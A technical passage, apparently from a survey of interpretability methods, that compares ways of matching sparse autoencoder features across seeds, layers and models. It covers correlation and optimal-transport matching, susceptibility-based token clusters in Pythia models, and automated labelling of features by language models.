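| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Whether this is a match depends on the measure. The thresholds below are examples:

| Measure | Calculation | Value | Example threshold | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90 / 100 | 90% | At least 80% | Yes |
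| Activity outside the cluster | 910 / 99,900 | 0.9% | At most 5% | Yes |
| Precision | 90 / 1,000 | 9% | At least 50% | No |
| Jaccard overlap | 90 / 1,010 | 0.09 | At least 0.5 | No |

The cluster might contain opening brackets in function calls, while the feature responds to opening brackets of every kind. The feature would then cover the cluster, but the two would not represent the same pattern. Recall can show only that the feature covers the cluster. Gordon and colleagues' rule for clusters is also one-sided, although it counts only unusually strong activations.

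Limiting a feature's activity outside the cluster does little to address this, because few features exceed the limit. In the example, the feature is active on 910 tokens outside the cluster. These are 91% of its active tokens, but under 1% of the 99,900 tokens outside the cluster. In a dictionary of 30,000 features with 300 active per token, the average feature is active on 1% of tokens, so most features would pass a 5% limit for any small cluster. The fraction of tokens on which the cluster and feature agree is even less useful. It is 99% in the example, almost entirely because most tokens are in neither set.

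Jaccard overlap has the opposite weakness, since a difference in size alone can make it small. With 100 tokens in one set and 1,000 in the other, it cannot exceed 0.1, so the 0.09 in the example is close to the maximum. It also doesn't show which set is larger. A feature active on just 9 tokens, all of them in the cluster, has the same Jaccard overlap of 0.09, but its recall is 9% and its precision is 100%. Reporting recall and precision together distinguishes a feature broader than the cluster from one that covers only a small part of it.

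### Taking the strength of activation into account

All these measures treat a barely active feature the same as a strongly active one. The Pearson correlation uses the full values. If xₜ and yₜ are the activations of two features on token t, with means x̄ and ȳ and standard deviations σₓ and σᵧ, it is

r = mean of (xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / (σₓσᵧ)

The correlation is high when both features are well above their averages on the same tokens. Multiplying all of a feature's activations by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so differences in scale between SAEs don't affect it. To compare a feature with a cluster, one can set xₜ to 1 for tokens in the cluster and 0 for all others.

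In the example, the correlation depends on where the feature is strongest, even though the counts stay the same:

| Activation on the 90 shared tokens | Activation on the 910 other tokens | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.03 |

In the first row, the feature responds mainly to the cluster's pattern and has a long tail of weak activations elsewhere. In the last row, it mainly represents something else and is weakly active on most of the cluster. Recall is 90% in both cases. A cutoff that ignores weak activations would also distinguish the two cases, but the result would depend on the cutoff.

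Correlation is less reliable for rare features because a few tokens can determine the result. If two features are each active only once in the sample, and on the same token, their correlation is exactly 1. Such coincidences are likely with tens of thousands of candidates, so a comparison needs enough text for each feature to be active many times.

### Matching features across models

Two papers from 2024 used correlation to match features across language models. *Towards Universality*, by Wang, Ge and colleagues, compared Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size. Mamba models carry information along the text in a running state, whereas transformers such as Pythia use attention. The two models share a tokenizer and training data. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 features on every layer of both models and recorded the features' activations on a million tokens of web text.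 For each Pythia feature, they then found the highest correlation with any Mamba feature.

To interpret the average, they repeated the search in three other settings:

| What they compared | Mean highest correlation |
|---|---|
| SAEs on the same Pythia model, different SAE seed | 0.81 |
| SAEs on two Pythia models with different seeds | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
| Individual neurons of Pythia and Mamba, without SAEs | Near 0 |

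Changing only the SAE seed accounts for most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1. Changing the model seed as well lowers the average by a further 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.02. The 0.02 may slightly understate the effect of architecture, because the Mamba model has twice as many layers and so offers twice as many candidates. These SAEs also use ReLU with an L1 penalty, which tends to raise agreement across seeds.

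A feature from layer *l* of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its best match around layer 2*l* of Mamba's 24, at about the same relative depth. The search did not use layer depth, so this pattern is good evidence that many of the matches are not coincidences.

More than 30% of the Pythia features had a counterpart in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. However, Wang and colleagues found that correlations close to 1 typically belonged to features for single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. Features for more complex patterns mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, because two features with the same theme can differ in which examples activate them most. Most features that scored below about 0.2 were uninterpretable. A high threshold would therefore select mainly matches between single-token features, which are the least informative about what the models have learned because both models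 receive the identity of each token as input.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features from different models by their activations, then compared the features' directions to see whether they were arranged similarly in each model. For example, if the features for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, their counterparts might be close together in another, even if the two models use different coordinates.

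They paired each feature with its most highly correlated counterpart and removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding. They also required the two features to share a keyword among their five strongest tokens, and discarded cases where several features had the same counterpart. About 20% of the pairs usually remained. For these pairs, they compared the decoder directions with two measures that a rotation doesn't affect:

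- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions of variation. It then looks for combinations of these dimensions that correlate as highly as possible across the paired features, and averages the correlations.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two features within each SAE, and then correlates the two lists of distances.

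The baseline scores come from randomly shuffled pairs. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, against 0.009 for shuffled pairs, and the RSA score was 0.195, against 0.0004. Scores were generally highest between middle layers, and the first layer showed no significant similarity to any other.

The same held for groups of features about one topic. Between middle layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83 (0.15 when shuffled), and 228 features for time had a score of 0.59 (0.05 when shuffled). Smaller groups reach higher scores by chance, so each group needs its own baseline. Between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, 21 features for countries had a score of 0.39 (0.17 when shuffled), but the difference was not statistically significant.

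Lan and colleagues chose their method because models may have different coordinates, though McCann counts their paper among those that rely on decoder cosines. Their results also bear on McCann's claim. If two dictionaries differed only by a rotation, the distances between features would be the same in both, and RSA would give 1. A score of 0.195 is well above chance but far below 1. SVCCA allows each set of directions to be stretched and recombined as well as rotated, which makes high scores easier to reach. The models Lan and colleagues compared also differ more from one another than McCann's, which share an architecture and size.

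The comparison with shuffled pairs shows related arrangements only for the features that remained after filtering, which removed about 80% of the original pairs. Lan and colleagues report that filtering raised the scores considerably. The samples were also small, at 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models. A feature active on one token in 10,000 would appear about three times in such a sample, too few for a reliable correlation. Some sets of pairs with a mean correlation of about 0.6 had an SVCCA score of only 0.03, so similar activations didn't guarantee a similar arrangement.

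### Semantic optimal transport

Counts and correlations only measure whether features are active on exactly the same tokens. Two features that respond to different place names would therefore have little overlap. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, compare the activation vectors on which features are active, so that activity on similar tokens can count as partial agreement. They use the method to match features between layers of one model. A transformer's layers have activation vectors with the same number of dimensions, but the activations vary in different ways, which makes decoder cosines less reliable between layers that are far apart.

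To compare feature *i* at layer A with feature *j* at layer B, the method works as follows:

1. For each feature, find the tokens on which it is most active (500 in the main experiments).
2. Give each token a weight, equal to the feature's activation on it divided by the sum over the selected tokens. The weights of each feature then add up to 1.
3. Represent every selected token by its activation vector at layer A, including the tokens selected for the feature at layer B. Both features are now weighted clouds of points in the same space.
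4. Calculate the distance C_pq between each point p of the first cloud and each point q of the second.
5. Find the cheapest way to move the weight of the first cloud onto the second.

If π_pq is the amount of weight moved from p to q, the distance between the features is

D(i, j) = the minimum of Σ π_pq C_pq

The minimum is taken over all plans that move all the weight from each point in the first cloud and deliver the required weight to each point in the second. This minimum is the Wasserstein distance, a standard way to compare distributions. The match for feature *i* is the feature *j* with the smallest distance. To save time, Cao and colleagues compute the full distance only for the 25 candidates whose average positions are closest to that of feature *i*.

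Optimal transport accounts for how a feature's weight is spread out, which a comparison of averages misses. Suppose feature X has half its weight at position 0 on a line and half at 10, feature Y has half at 1 and half at 11, and feature Z has all its weight at 5. Comparing averages matches X with Z, since both have an average position of 5, while Y's is 6. Optimal transport matches X with Y, which has the same two-part pattern, because each half of X's weight moves only 1 step to reach Y but 5 steps to reach Z.

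Cao and colleagues tested the method on 100 features per setting. One language model wrote a description of each feature from its active tokens and then judged whether the descriptions of matched features were similar. The table compares the share judged similar with the share under cosine matching of decoder directions:

| Model and layers | Optimal transport | Cosine matching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layers 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% |
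| GPT-2, layers 5 and 11 | 23.2% | 20.0% |
| GPT-2, layers 0 and 11 | 17.2% | 12.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 20.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 12 and 25 | 33.6% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 0 and 25 | 34.8% | 8.4% |

Optimal transport did better in every row, but the difference is large only on Gemma. The gap of two percentage points on GPT-2 is two features out of 100. The models may differ because their SAEs were trained on different types of activations. The GPT-2 SAEs take as input the running vector to which every layer adds its output, so a direction can persist from one layer to the next. The Gemma SAEs take the separate output of each MLP block, where there is less reason to expect neighbouring layers to use the same directions.

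Most of the gain on Gemma seems to come from using activations on the same text, not from the transport calculation. A simpler version that only compares the average positions of the two clouds reached 55.2% on layers 12 and 13, close to the full method's 58.6%. On layers 12 and 25 it did better than the full method, with 39.6% against 33.6%. When Cao and colleagues represented each feature by only its most active token, 37.6% of the matches between layers 12 and 13 were still judged similar, well above cosine matching. Using sixteen tokens gave 61.0%, about as good as using 500.

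The evaluation also favours methods of this kind, because optimal transport picks features whose strongest tokens are similar, and the judge works from descriptions based on a feature's active tokens. In a second test, which replaced the original features with their matches, the approaches performed almost equally well. On Gemma's layers 12 and 13, the model's prediction loss was 2.7478 with optimal transport and 2.7477 with cosine matching.

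A third test used people instead of a language model as judges. It covered features that respond to sums of two single-digit numbers, such as one that is active whenever the first number is 5. Ten volunteers saw the features' activation patterns over all 100 sums, without knowing which method had proposed each match, and rated the matches from optimal transport well above those from cosine matching. This shows that optimal transport can distinguish features that a short description might merge, although the volunteers were again judging activations.

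Cao and colleagues compared only features within one model. The same calculation could compare features from separately trained models that share a tokenizer, if one model's vectors were used to represent the tokens selected for each feature. Both sets of vectors would then be in the same coordinate system, so no rotation would be needed, but the distances could depend on which model supplied the vectors.

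## Response-based clusters compared with SAE features

Gordon and colleagues derived their clusters from Pythia-14M's responses to changes in its data, whereas everything compared so far came from activation vectors. If these clusters contain the same tokens on which SAE features are active, the agreement can't be merely the result of two methods splitting up the same vectors.

### How a component responds to a token

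*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) borrows the idea of susceptibility from physics, where it describes how strongly a material responds to a small outside influence such as a magnetic field. For a neural network, the influence is a small change in the data.

The definition starts from many settings of the weights w close to the trained weights w\*. Each setting has a probability:

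p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w\*‖²)

L(w) is the average loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next. The first term makes weights with a high loss unlikely, and the second keeps the weights close to their trained values. The researcher chooses the constants nβ and γ, which Gordon and colleagues set to 3 and 300 for Pythia-14M.

A component C is a part of the network, such as an attention head (which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones). Its observable φ_C(w) is the change in average loss, L(w) − L(w\*), when only the weights in C vary and all others keep their trained values.

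Now suppose that one particular token y after one particular context x gets slightly more weight in the data. If ℓ_xy(w) is the loss on that token, the average loss becomes (1 − h)L(w) + hℓ_xy(w) for some small h. This changes which weight settings are probable, and so changes the average of φ_C. The susceptibility is the rate at which that average changes as h rises from zero, divided by nβ. Because h appears only in the exponent, the derivative is a covariance:

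χ_xy = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)]

It is therefore enough to sample weights from the original distribution and record the losses, without retraining the model on altered data. Gordon and colleagues took 400 samples (four runs of 100) with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise.

A small invented example shows how the sign works. Three samples of the weights in C give these losses for tokens A and B:

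| Sample | Rise in average loss, φ_C | Loss on A minus average loss | Loss on B minus average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −1.9 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −1.7 | −1.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The covariance is about 0.013 for A and −0.013 for B, so the susceptibilities are −0.013 and 0.013. When changes to C harm the model in general, they harm its prediction of A even more, which suggests that C helps predict A. The same changes make B more likely, which suggests that C normally makes B less likely. Baker and colleagues call these two cases expression and suppression.

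Repeating the calculation for all 32 components of Pythia-14M gives each token a susceptibility vector of 32 numbers. This vector describes how the prediction of that token depends on the weights of each component, while an activation vector describes the model's internal state at the token with the weights fixed. Susceptibilities also aren't just another way to express simpler measurements, such as a token's loss or the change in its loss after removing a component. In a transformer with 3 million parameters, Baker and colleagues found that susceptibilities had only a very small correlation with either.

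### Why similar tokens should have similar responses

Gordon and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect clusters. They describe the text as a mixture of modes, patterns that link certain contexts to certain next tokens. The modes come from a singular value decomposition of the table of probabilities q(y | x) for each token y after each context x.

Their example has three equally common contexts, all ending in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first, a newline always follows the second, and either may follow the third. If both are equally likely after the third, the decomposition has one mode that all three contexts share and another that contrasts capitalised words with newlines. The third context has no weight on the contrast because it favours neither.

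Each token's susceptibility vector is then a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes:

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄

The weights s_αβ(xy) depend only on the text and measure how strongly the context pattern α and the continuation pattern β together account for y following x. The vectors χ_αβ are the model's responses, and χ̄ is a constant that makes the average susceptibility zero. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, so their susceptibility vectors lie close together. Two tokens' vectors can also be close because the model hasn't learned to distinguish two patterns, so its response to the difference between them is near zero.

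The full table of probabilities for real text is unknown, so Gordon and colleagues can't compute its modes and compare them with the clusters. The theory explains how clusters could form, but evidence that a given cluster reflects one pattern has to come from the cluster's contents.

### From 780,000 tokens to 510 clusters

The sample contains 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of the Pile, including computer code, legal opinions, emails and scientific abstracts. Gordon and colleagues first rescaled each component's susceptibilities to the same mean and spread, then subtracted each token's average from its vector. The subtraction removes a response that the components share. One direction accounts for 71% of the variance in the susceptibilities, and without the subtraction it would dominate the distances between tokens.

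They then built a graph that joins each token to its 45 nearest neighbours. The weight of an edge between tokens with vectors x and y is

exp(−‖x − y‖² / (σₓσᵧ))

where σₓ and σᵧ are the distances from each token to its 45th neighbour. Dividing by them allows for tokens lying closer together in some regions than in others.

In such a graph, a good cluster has strong edges inside it and weak or few edges leading out. Conductance measures this:

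conductance(S) = weight of edges leaving S / total edge weight at the tokens in S

The formula applies to sets that hold less than half of the graph's total weight. If the edges at a group's tokens have a total weight of 1,000 and the edges that leave the group have a weight of 150, its conductance is 0.15. A small random set has a conductance close to 1 because nearly all of its tokens' neighbours are outside the set.

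Checking every possible set is out of the question, so the algorithm searches around one token at a time:

1. Pick a random token that the search hasn't yet dealt with.
2. Follow a random walk along the edges, with a 0.1% chance at each step of jumping back to the start, and rank tokens by how often the walk visits them. An approximation limits the ranking to roughly 10,000 tokens.
3. Find the point in the ranking at which the tokens above it have the lowest conductance.
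4. If those tokens make up more than 99% of the ranking, treat the whole ranking as part of the dense main body and set it aside. If there are fewer than 20, set aside only the starting token. Otherwise, save them as a cluster.
5. Repeat until less than 0.1% of the tokens remain.

The search produced 510 clusters, which average 976 tokens each and together contain about 64% of the sample. They range from 60 tokens, in a cluster of dashes, to 7,071, in a cluster of prepositions. A match rate over clusters counts each one equally, regardless of size.

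The mix of text also affects which clusters exist. One of the 13 parts, dm_mathematics, is made up of computer-generated maths problems with very repetitive wording. It appears in more than 100 of the 510 labels, although it supplies only one thirteenth of the tokens. A sample with fewer maths problems would produce a different set of clusters, and perhaps a different match rate.

### Evidence that the clusters are meaningful

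The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a label for each cluster, and Gordon and colleagues reviewed the labels by hand. Many clusters separate different uses of the same token. For example, asterisks used for multiplication are in different clusters from asterisks that mark italics. Other clusters group different tokens that have the same role, such as the letters h, u, y, o and w as variables after a multiplication sign. A few clusters have no clear pattern, and one is labeled "Not clear".

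To check the labels, they drew 30 examples from each of twelve clusters and assessed whether each example fitted a common theme. In seven clusters, more than 90% of the examples fitted, and only one cluster scored below 75%. These scores exclude unclear cases. In the cluster of dashes, for example, 25 examples fitted, 2 did not and 3 were unclear, so it scored 25 out of 27, or 93%. All the randomly chosen clusters scored above 90%, but others were picked as illustrations for their content or variety, so the results are weaker evidence about typical clusters than results from twelve random clusters would be.

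Another test replaced the weight samples with plain Gaussian noise around the trained weights. Setting nβ to zero does this, because the loss then no longer affects which settings are likely. If the clusters had stayed the same, the shape of the loss around the trained model would not have mattered. They changed considerably:

| | Usual sampling | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters found | 510 | 288 |
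| Average tokens per cluster | 976 | 567 |
| Average variety of tokens (entropy) | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Variance along the main direction | 71% | 87% |

With Gaussian noise, the components respond more alike, so their responses are less useful for telling tokens apart. For example, opening and closing quotation marks have separate clusters under the usual sampling but not with Gaussian noise. This is good evidence that the usual samples contain information that noise alone lacks. It doesn't show whether that information brings the clusters closer to SAE features, because Gordon and colleagues report a match rate only for the 510 clusters.

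They also tested whether the clusters persist in five larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they computed susceptibilities for the same tokens, built a new graph and measured the conductance of the original clusters in it. The conductance was well below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens, so the clusters do persist to some degree. However, random sets are a weak baseline. A random selection of commas might also have a conductance below 1, because they are all the same token.

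Repeating the full search on the larger models produced fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. Most of their patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including that more weights are harder to sample and that distances between longer vectors are noisier. Larger models may also respond to more patterns at once, which would blur the boundaries between clusters.

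### The matching rule

Gordon and colleagues used SAEs for Pythia-70M because none were available for Pythia-14M. The SAEs came from the study by Lan and colleagues, who got them from EleutherAI. Both papers describe them as SAEs on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. However, the model card for EleutherAI's *sae-pythia-70m-32k*, a set with the same number of features, lists MLP block outputs as the training data. Anyone repeating the comparison would need to confirm which set it used.

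For each cluster, Gordon and colleagues sampled up to 30 of its tokens in context and applied the following rule:

1. Cut out a window of about 60 tokens centred on the cluster's token, the target, and run Pythia-70M and the SAEs on it.
2. For each feature, find the 90th percentile of its activations in the window. The threshold is this value or 0.1, whichever is larger.
3. Count the feature as unusually active if its activation at the target reaches the threshold.
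4. Calculate the feature's activation frequency, which is the share of the sampled contexts in which it is unusually active at the target.
5. Rank the features by their average activation at the targets. The match is the first of the top-ranked features with an activation frequency of at least 80%.

As a baseline, they then measured how often each matched feature passes the same test on contexts from 20 randomly chosen other clusters, using up to 30 contexts from each (up to 600 in total).

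This rule matched 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%), and almost all of the baselines were below 5%. The main text includes a low baseline in its definition of a match, but the detailed method gives no cutoff for it. A 5% cutoff would remove few of the 259 matches, so its absence makes little difference to the result. The abstract in the ICML 2026 programme still gives 510 clusters and a match rate of 50%.

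Gordon and colleagues illustrate the result with two clusters:

| Cluster | Contents | Matched feature | Activation frequency | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C95 | Opening brackets after function names in algebra problems | 834, layer 3 | 93.3% | 4.3% |
| C250 | "True" and "False" as answers to maths problems | 16089, layer 4 | 90% | 0.2% |

With 30 contexts, these frequencies correspond to 28 and 27 passes. The match for C250 is more interesting because the feature covers two different words with the same role. Its baseline of 0.2% is about one context in 600.

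The 4.3% baseline for C95 is harder to interpret because it corresponds to about 26 of 600 contexts, which could be scattered over all 20 clusters or come almost entirely from one. Two other clusters, C81 and C349, also contain opening brackets after function names. If the random selection included one of them, that cluster could account for the whole baseline. A baseline below 5% rules out features that are active almost everywhere, but a feature could still completely cover one in twenty of the other clusters, or about 25 clusters.

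### How the rule affects the rate

Several choices in the rule make a match easier or harder to find:

| Choice | Likely effect on the rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold that falls to 0.1 | Up | Weak activity can count as unusual |
| A search through 98,304 features | Up | More near misses have a chance to pass |
| Measuring activations at the target token | Up | Recognising the token itself may be enough |
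| Requiring a single feature to pass | Down | Several narrower features can't form a match together |
| Only about 30 tokens before the target | Down | Features that depend on earlier text may stay inactive |
| Testing only the top-ranked features | Down | A suitable feature with small activations may go untested |
| Up to 30 contexts per cluster | Either way | Features near 80% pass or fail partly by luck |
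| Clusters and features from different models | Either way | The models may represent a pattern differently |

The threshold is much less strict for rare features than the phrase "unusually active" suggests. In a window of 60 tokens, a feature active on five or fewer tokens has a 90th percentile of zero, so its threshold is 0.1. Most SAE features are this rare. Such a feature would pass with an activation of 0.3 on the target token, even if its activation was 5 on three other tokens in the window. For comparison, the activations of feature 834 in the examples for C95 reach 6.33.

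The ranking step partly prevents such matches, because a feature with weak activations at the targets is unlikely to rank near the top. How well this works depends on how many top-ranked features the procedure tests, which Gordon and colleagues don't state. For a feature that is active on most tokens, the percentile protects against such matches, because the feature can reach it on only about a tenth of the window.

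If an unrelated feature has a 5% chance of passing on each context, independently of the others, it is so unlikely to pass on 24 out of 30 that even 98,304 attempts would almost never produce a match by coincidence. The search is more likely to find features that are related to the cluster but fall short of 80%.

The binomial distribution gives the chance that a feature passes on at least 24 of 30 independently sampled contexts:

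| True activation frequency | Chance of counting as a match |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 80% | 61% |
| 90% | 97% |

A feature with a true frequency of 70% thus has about one chance in six of passing. If five such features had independent results, the chance of at least one passing would be 58%. The real figure would be lower, since all features are tested on the same 30 contexts and their results are likely to be correlated. The procedure also ranks features on the same contexts it uses to test them, which favours features that happen to do well on that sample. Using fresh contexts for the final test would remove this advantage.

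Sampling can also cause a cluster to miss a valid match. If the only suitable feature has a true frequency of exactly 80%, the cluster goes unmatched 39% of the time. Whether sampling raises or lowers the total number of matches depends on how many clusters have their best feature just below 80% and how many just above it. The published distribution of frequencies covers only the 259 matched features, so it doesn't show how many clusters narrowly failed to match.

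A susceptibility concerns the model's prediction of a target token, which the model makes before it receives that token as input. The SAE activations are measured at the target token's own position, where the model already has it as input. A feature that only recognises the word "States" can therefore match a cluster in which "States" follows "United", even if the feature plays no part in predicting the word.

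The difference between the models could lower or raise the match rate. Pythia-70M may lack a feature for a pattern to which Pythia-14M responds, or it may have a clearer one because it is larger. The clusters' conductance persists in the larger model, which is reassuring, but this result concerns the model's responses, not its activations. Gordon and colleagues also clustered the responses of Pythia-70M and found 254 clusters. Matching those clusters with the same SAEs would have been a more direct comparison because it would have removed the difference between models, although there would have been half as many clusters to match.

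### Which clusters have a match

The average of 50.8% hides a large difference between kinds of cluster. Gordon and colleagues list 23 clusters for fixed phrases and give 18 examples of higher-level patterns, which cover different tokens with a shared role or depend on a longer structure. Their full table of clusters shows which of these have a match:

| Clusters | Number | With a match | Match rate |
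|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrases, such as "States" after "United" | 23 | 20 | 87% |
| All clusters | 510 | 259 | 50.8% |
| Examples of higher-level patterns | 18 | 3 | 17% |

The 18 examples are not a random sample, but the gap is large. A fixed-phrase cluster consists almost entirely of one token, so a feature for that token can match it. The cluster of modal verbs after a subject contains "will", "should", "would" and "must". If the SAE has a separate feature for each verb, it represents every token in the cluster, but no single feature reaches 80%. The low match rate could therefore mean that the SAEs lack the broader patterns, or only that they split each pattern across several features. When Wang and colleagues compared SAEs on Pythia and Mamba, the closest matches were also typically features for single tokens.

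Clusters with almost the same label can also differ in whether they match a feature. Feature 834 in layer 3 matches two of the three clusters of brackets after function names, C95 and C349, but the third, C81, has no match. Only one of two clusters for "with" in "associated with" has a match, and the same is true of two clusters for "://" in web addresses. The clusters in each group may differ in ways that their labels don't describe, but some of these failures probably reflect the 80% cutoff and the choice of contexts, so they are weak evidence that the SAEs lack a feature for the pattern.

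In other cases, several clusters share one feature. Feature 30019 in layer 2 matches four clusters of indentation in code and other structured text, as would be natural if the clustering separates kinds of indentation that the SAE represents with one feature. More puzzlingly, feature 18262 in layer 4 matches repeated newlines in legal documents, line breaks within legal text, hyphens in lists of dates, and negations such as "don't" after a pronoun. A feature can pass the test on at least 80% of the contexts in each of these clusters without representing what the labels describe. The 259 matched clusters therefore involve fewer than 259 features, and some of the matches are little help in identifying what the cluster and the feature have in common.

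### One cluster but several features per token

Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate, because several features are normally active on a token while the clustering assigns it to at most one group. They conclude that the comparison supports consistency between the methods but doesn't establish a one-to-one correspondence. Their abstract is less cautious and presents the 50% match rate as validation that both methods "recover similar structure". The evidence supports at least a modest version of that claim for the fixed phrases, since most of these clusters have a feature that is regularly active on their tokens. For the higher-level patterns, a test that allowed several features to cover a cluster together could distinguish patterns that the SAEs split across several features from those they miss.

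## Comparing labels written by people and by language models

A label is a short description of what a feature or cluster responds to, such as "percent symbols after numbers". Because labels are plain text, they can be compared even when two models lack the shared coordinates needed for cosines and the shared tokenizer needed for counting shared tokens. However, the comparison also depends on how well each label fits its feature. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) lists labels, directions, activations and effects on the output as possible grounds for calling two features the same, and notes that these can disagree. Its framework covers all of these except labels.

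### How a feature or cluster gets a label

A dictionary with tens of thousands of features is too large for people to label by hand, so language models now write most labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a widely used procedure:

1. Run the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
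2. For each feature, pick 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it is active, mark the active tokens and list their activation strengths.
3. Ask a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) to summarise what the marked tokens have in common.

A cluster has no activation strengths, so a sample of its tokens in context is enough to label it. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the response-based clusters in roughly this way.

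Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the passages with the strongest activations are short and specific but often don't fit the weaker activations. Labels based on passages from the whole range cover more cases but can be too broad.

Some features are hard to label whichever passages are chosen. A feature that depends on text more than 32 tokens back will look arbitrary, and a rarely active one may have too few examples. In an SAE with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens, and 30% were active at most 200 times. Other features are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by what activates them. One makes Gemma output words related to reputation, although the passages that activate it have no obvious theme.

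### Testing a label by detection and fuzzing

A good label should let a reader predict where the feature is active. In the detection test, a language model receives the label and a mix of passages, and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each passage. In the fuzzing test, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the feature is active on those tokens. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, guessing scores about 0.5 on either test.

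Fuzzing and detection reveal different faults in a label. Suppose a feature is active on the word "may" in contracts but not elsewhere, and its label is "the word 'may'". The label scores well in fuzzing because most of the wrongly marked tokens will be other words. It scores worse in detection because the judge also accepts ordinary passages that happen to contain "may". Paulo and colleagues found this pattern for labels that give the right token but not the right context, and recommend using both tests.

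They also compared the scores with human ratings. People rated on a four-point scale how well 81 labels fitted particular passages, 700 in all. The rank correlation with these ratings (1 would mean that both put the labels in the same order) was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. It was 0.60 for an older test that takes more computation, in which a model predicts the strength of the activation on every token. These correlations are high enough for comparing large groups of labels, but the score for any one label could still be quite wrong.

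### Judging whether two labels name one concept

To use labels as evidence for a match, a person or language model has to judge whether two labels mean the same thing. Ideally the judge doesn't know which pairs a matching procedure proposed, and the test includes shuffled pairs, whose labels come from unrelated features. Labeling some features twice from different passages is also useful, because even two labels for the same feature won't always agree.

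An invented example shows how these extra pairs help. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of the proposed pairs, 10% of the shuffled pairs and 85% of the pairs in which both labels describe the same feature. If every proposed pair is either a true match or unrelated, and the share of true matches is p, then

0.85p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.70

This gives p = 0.8, so the raw rate of 70% would be an underestimate. If 40% of shuffled pairs were accepted instead of 10%, p would be 0.67.

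Song and colleagues compared labels across two seeds of a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M. They matched the features by decoder direction, sorted the pairs by cosine, and had a language model rate the similarity of the labels from 1 to 10, using 20 pairs from each range:

| Cosine of the pair | Pairs in this range | Mean rating of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
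| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

Pairs in the lowest cosine range can serve as a baseline in place of shuffled pairs. For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the chance formula gives a best match of 0.16, so pairs with a cosine of about 0.1 are no closer than unrelated directions. Ratings rise steadily with cosine above this range, which is good evidence that directions and labels tend to agree. The top range is too wide to show whether 0.7 is a sensible threshold, and the 100 rated pairs are less than 1% of the dictionary.

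A formula can replace the judge, but its scores also need a baseline. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) gives each pair of features a text similarity and a decoder cosine. A feature for "Let" and "Suppose" in mathematics and a feature for the term "immunohistochemical" in biology have a text similarity of 0.25, although their decoder cosine is −0.06. Another unrelated pair, female characters and the term "Visitor" in computer code, has a text similarity of 0.19. On this measure, a similarity of 0.2 between two labels is no evidence that they are related.

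Two labels can have the same meaning and both be wrong about their features. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) deals with a similar problem by using two scores to test new descriptions of SAE features. For the first, a language model compares each description with a reference description on a scale from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25. The second measures how well the description predicts the feature's activations.

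### Labels of shared and unshared features

Paulo and Belrose labelled all the features of two SAEs that differed only in their seed, and tested each label on 100 active and 100 inactive passages. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. Features that appeared under more seeds had higher scores on average, but many that appeared under only one seed also scored well.

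They also print five pairs of labels, with cosines from 0.10 to 0.97. These are two of them, with the label's detection score in brackets:

| Cosine | Label under seed 1 | Label under seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Percent signs on numbers that give a proportion or rate (0.95) | Percent sign showing a share of some quantity, usually after a number (0.97) |
| 0.10 | "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" (0.865) | One or a few characters inside a longer word, often in another language (0.56) |

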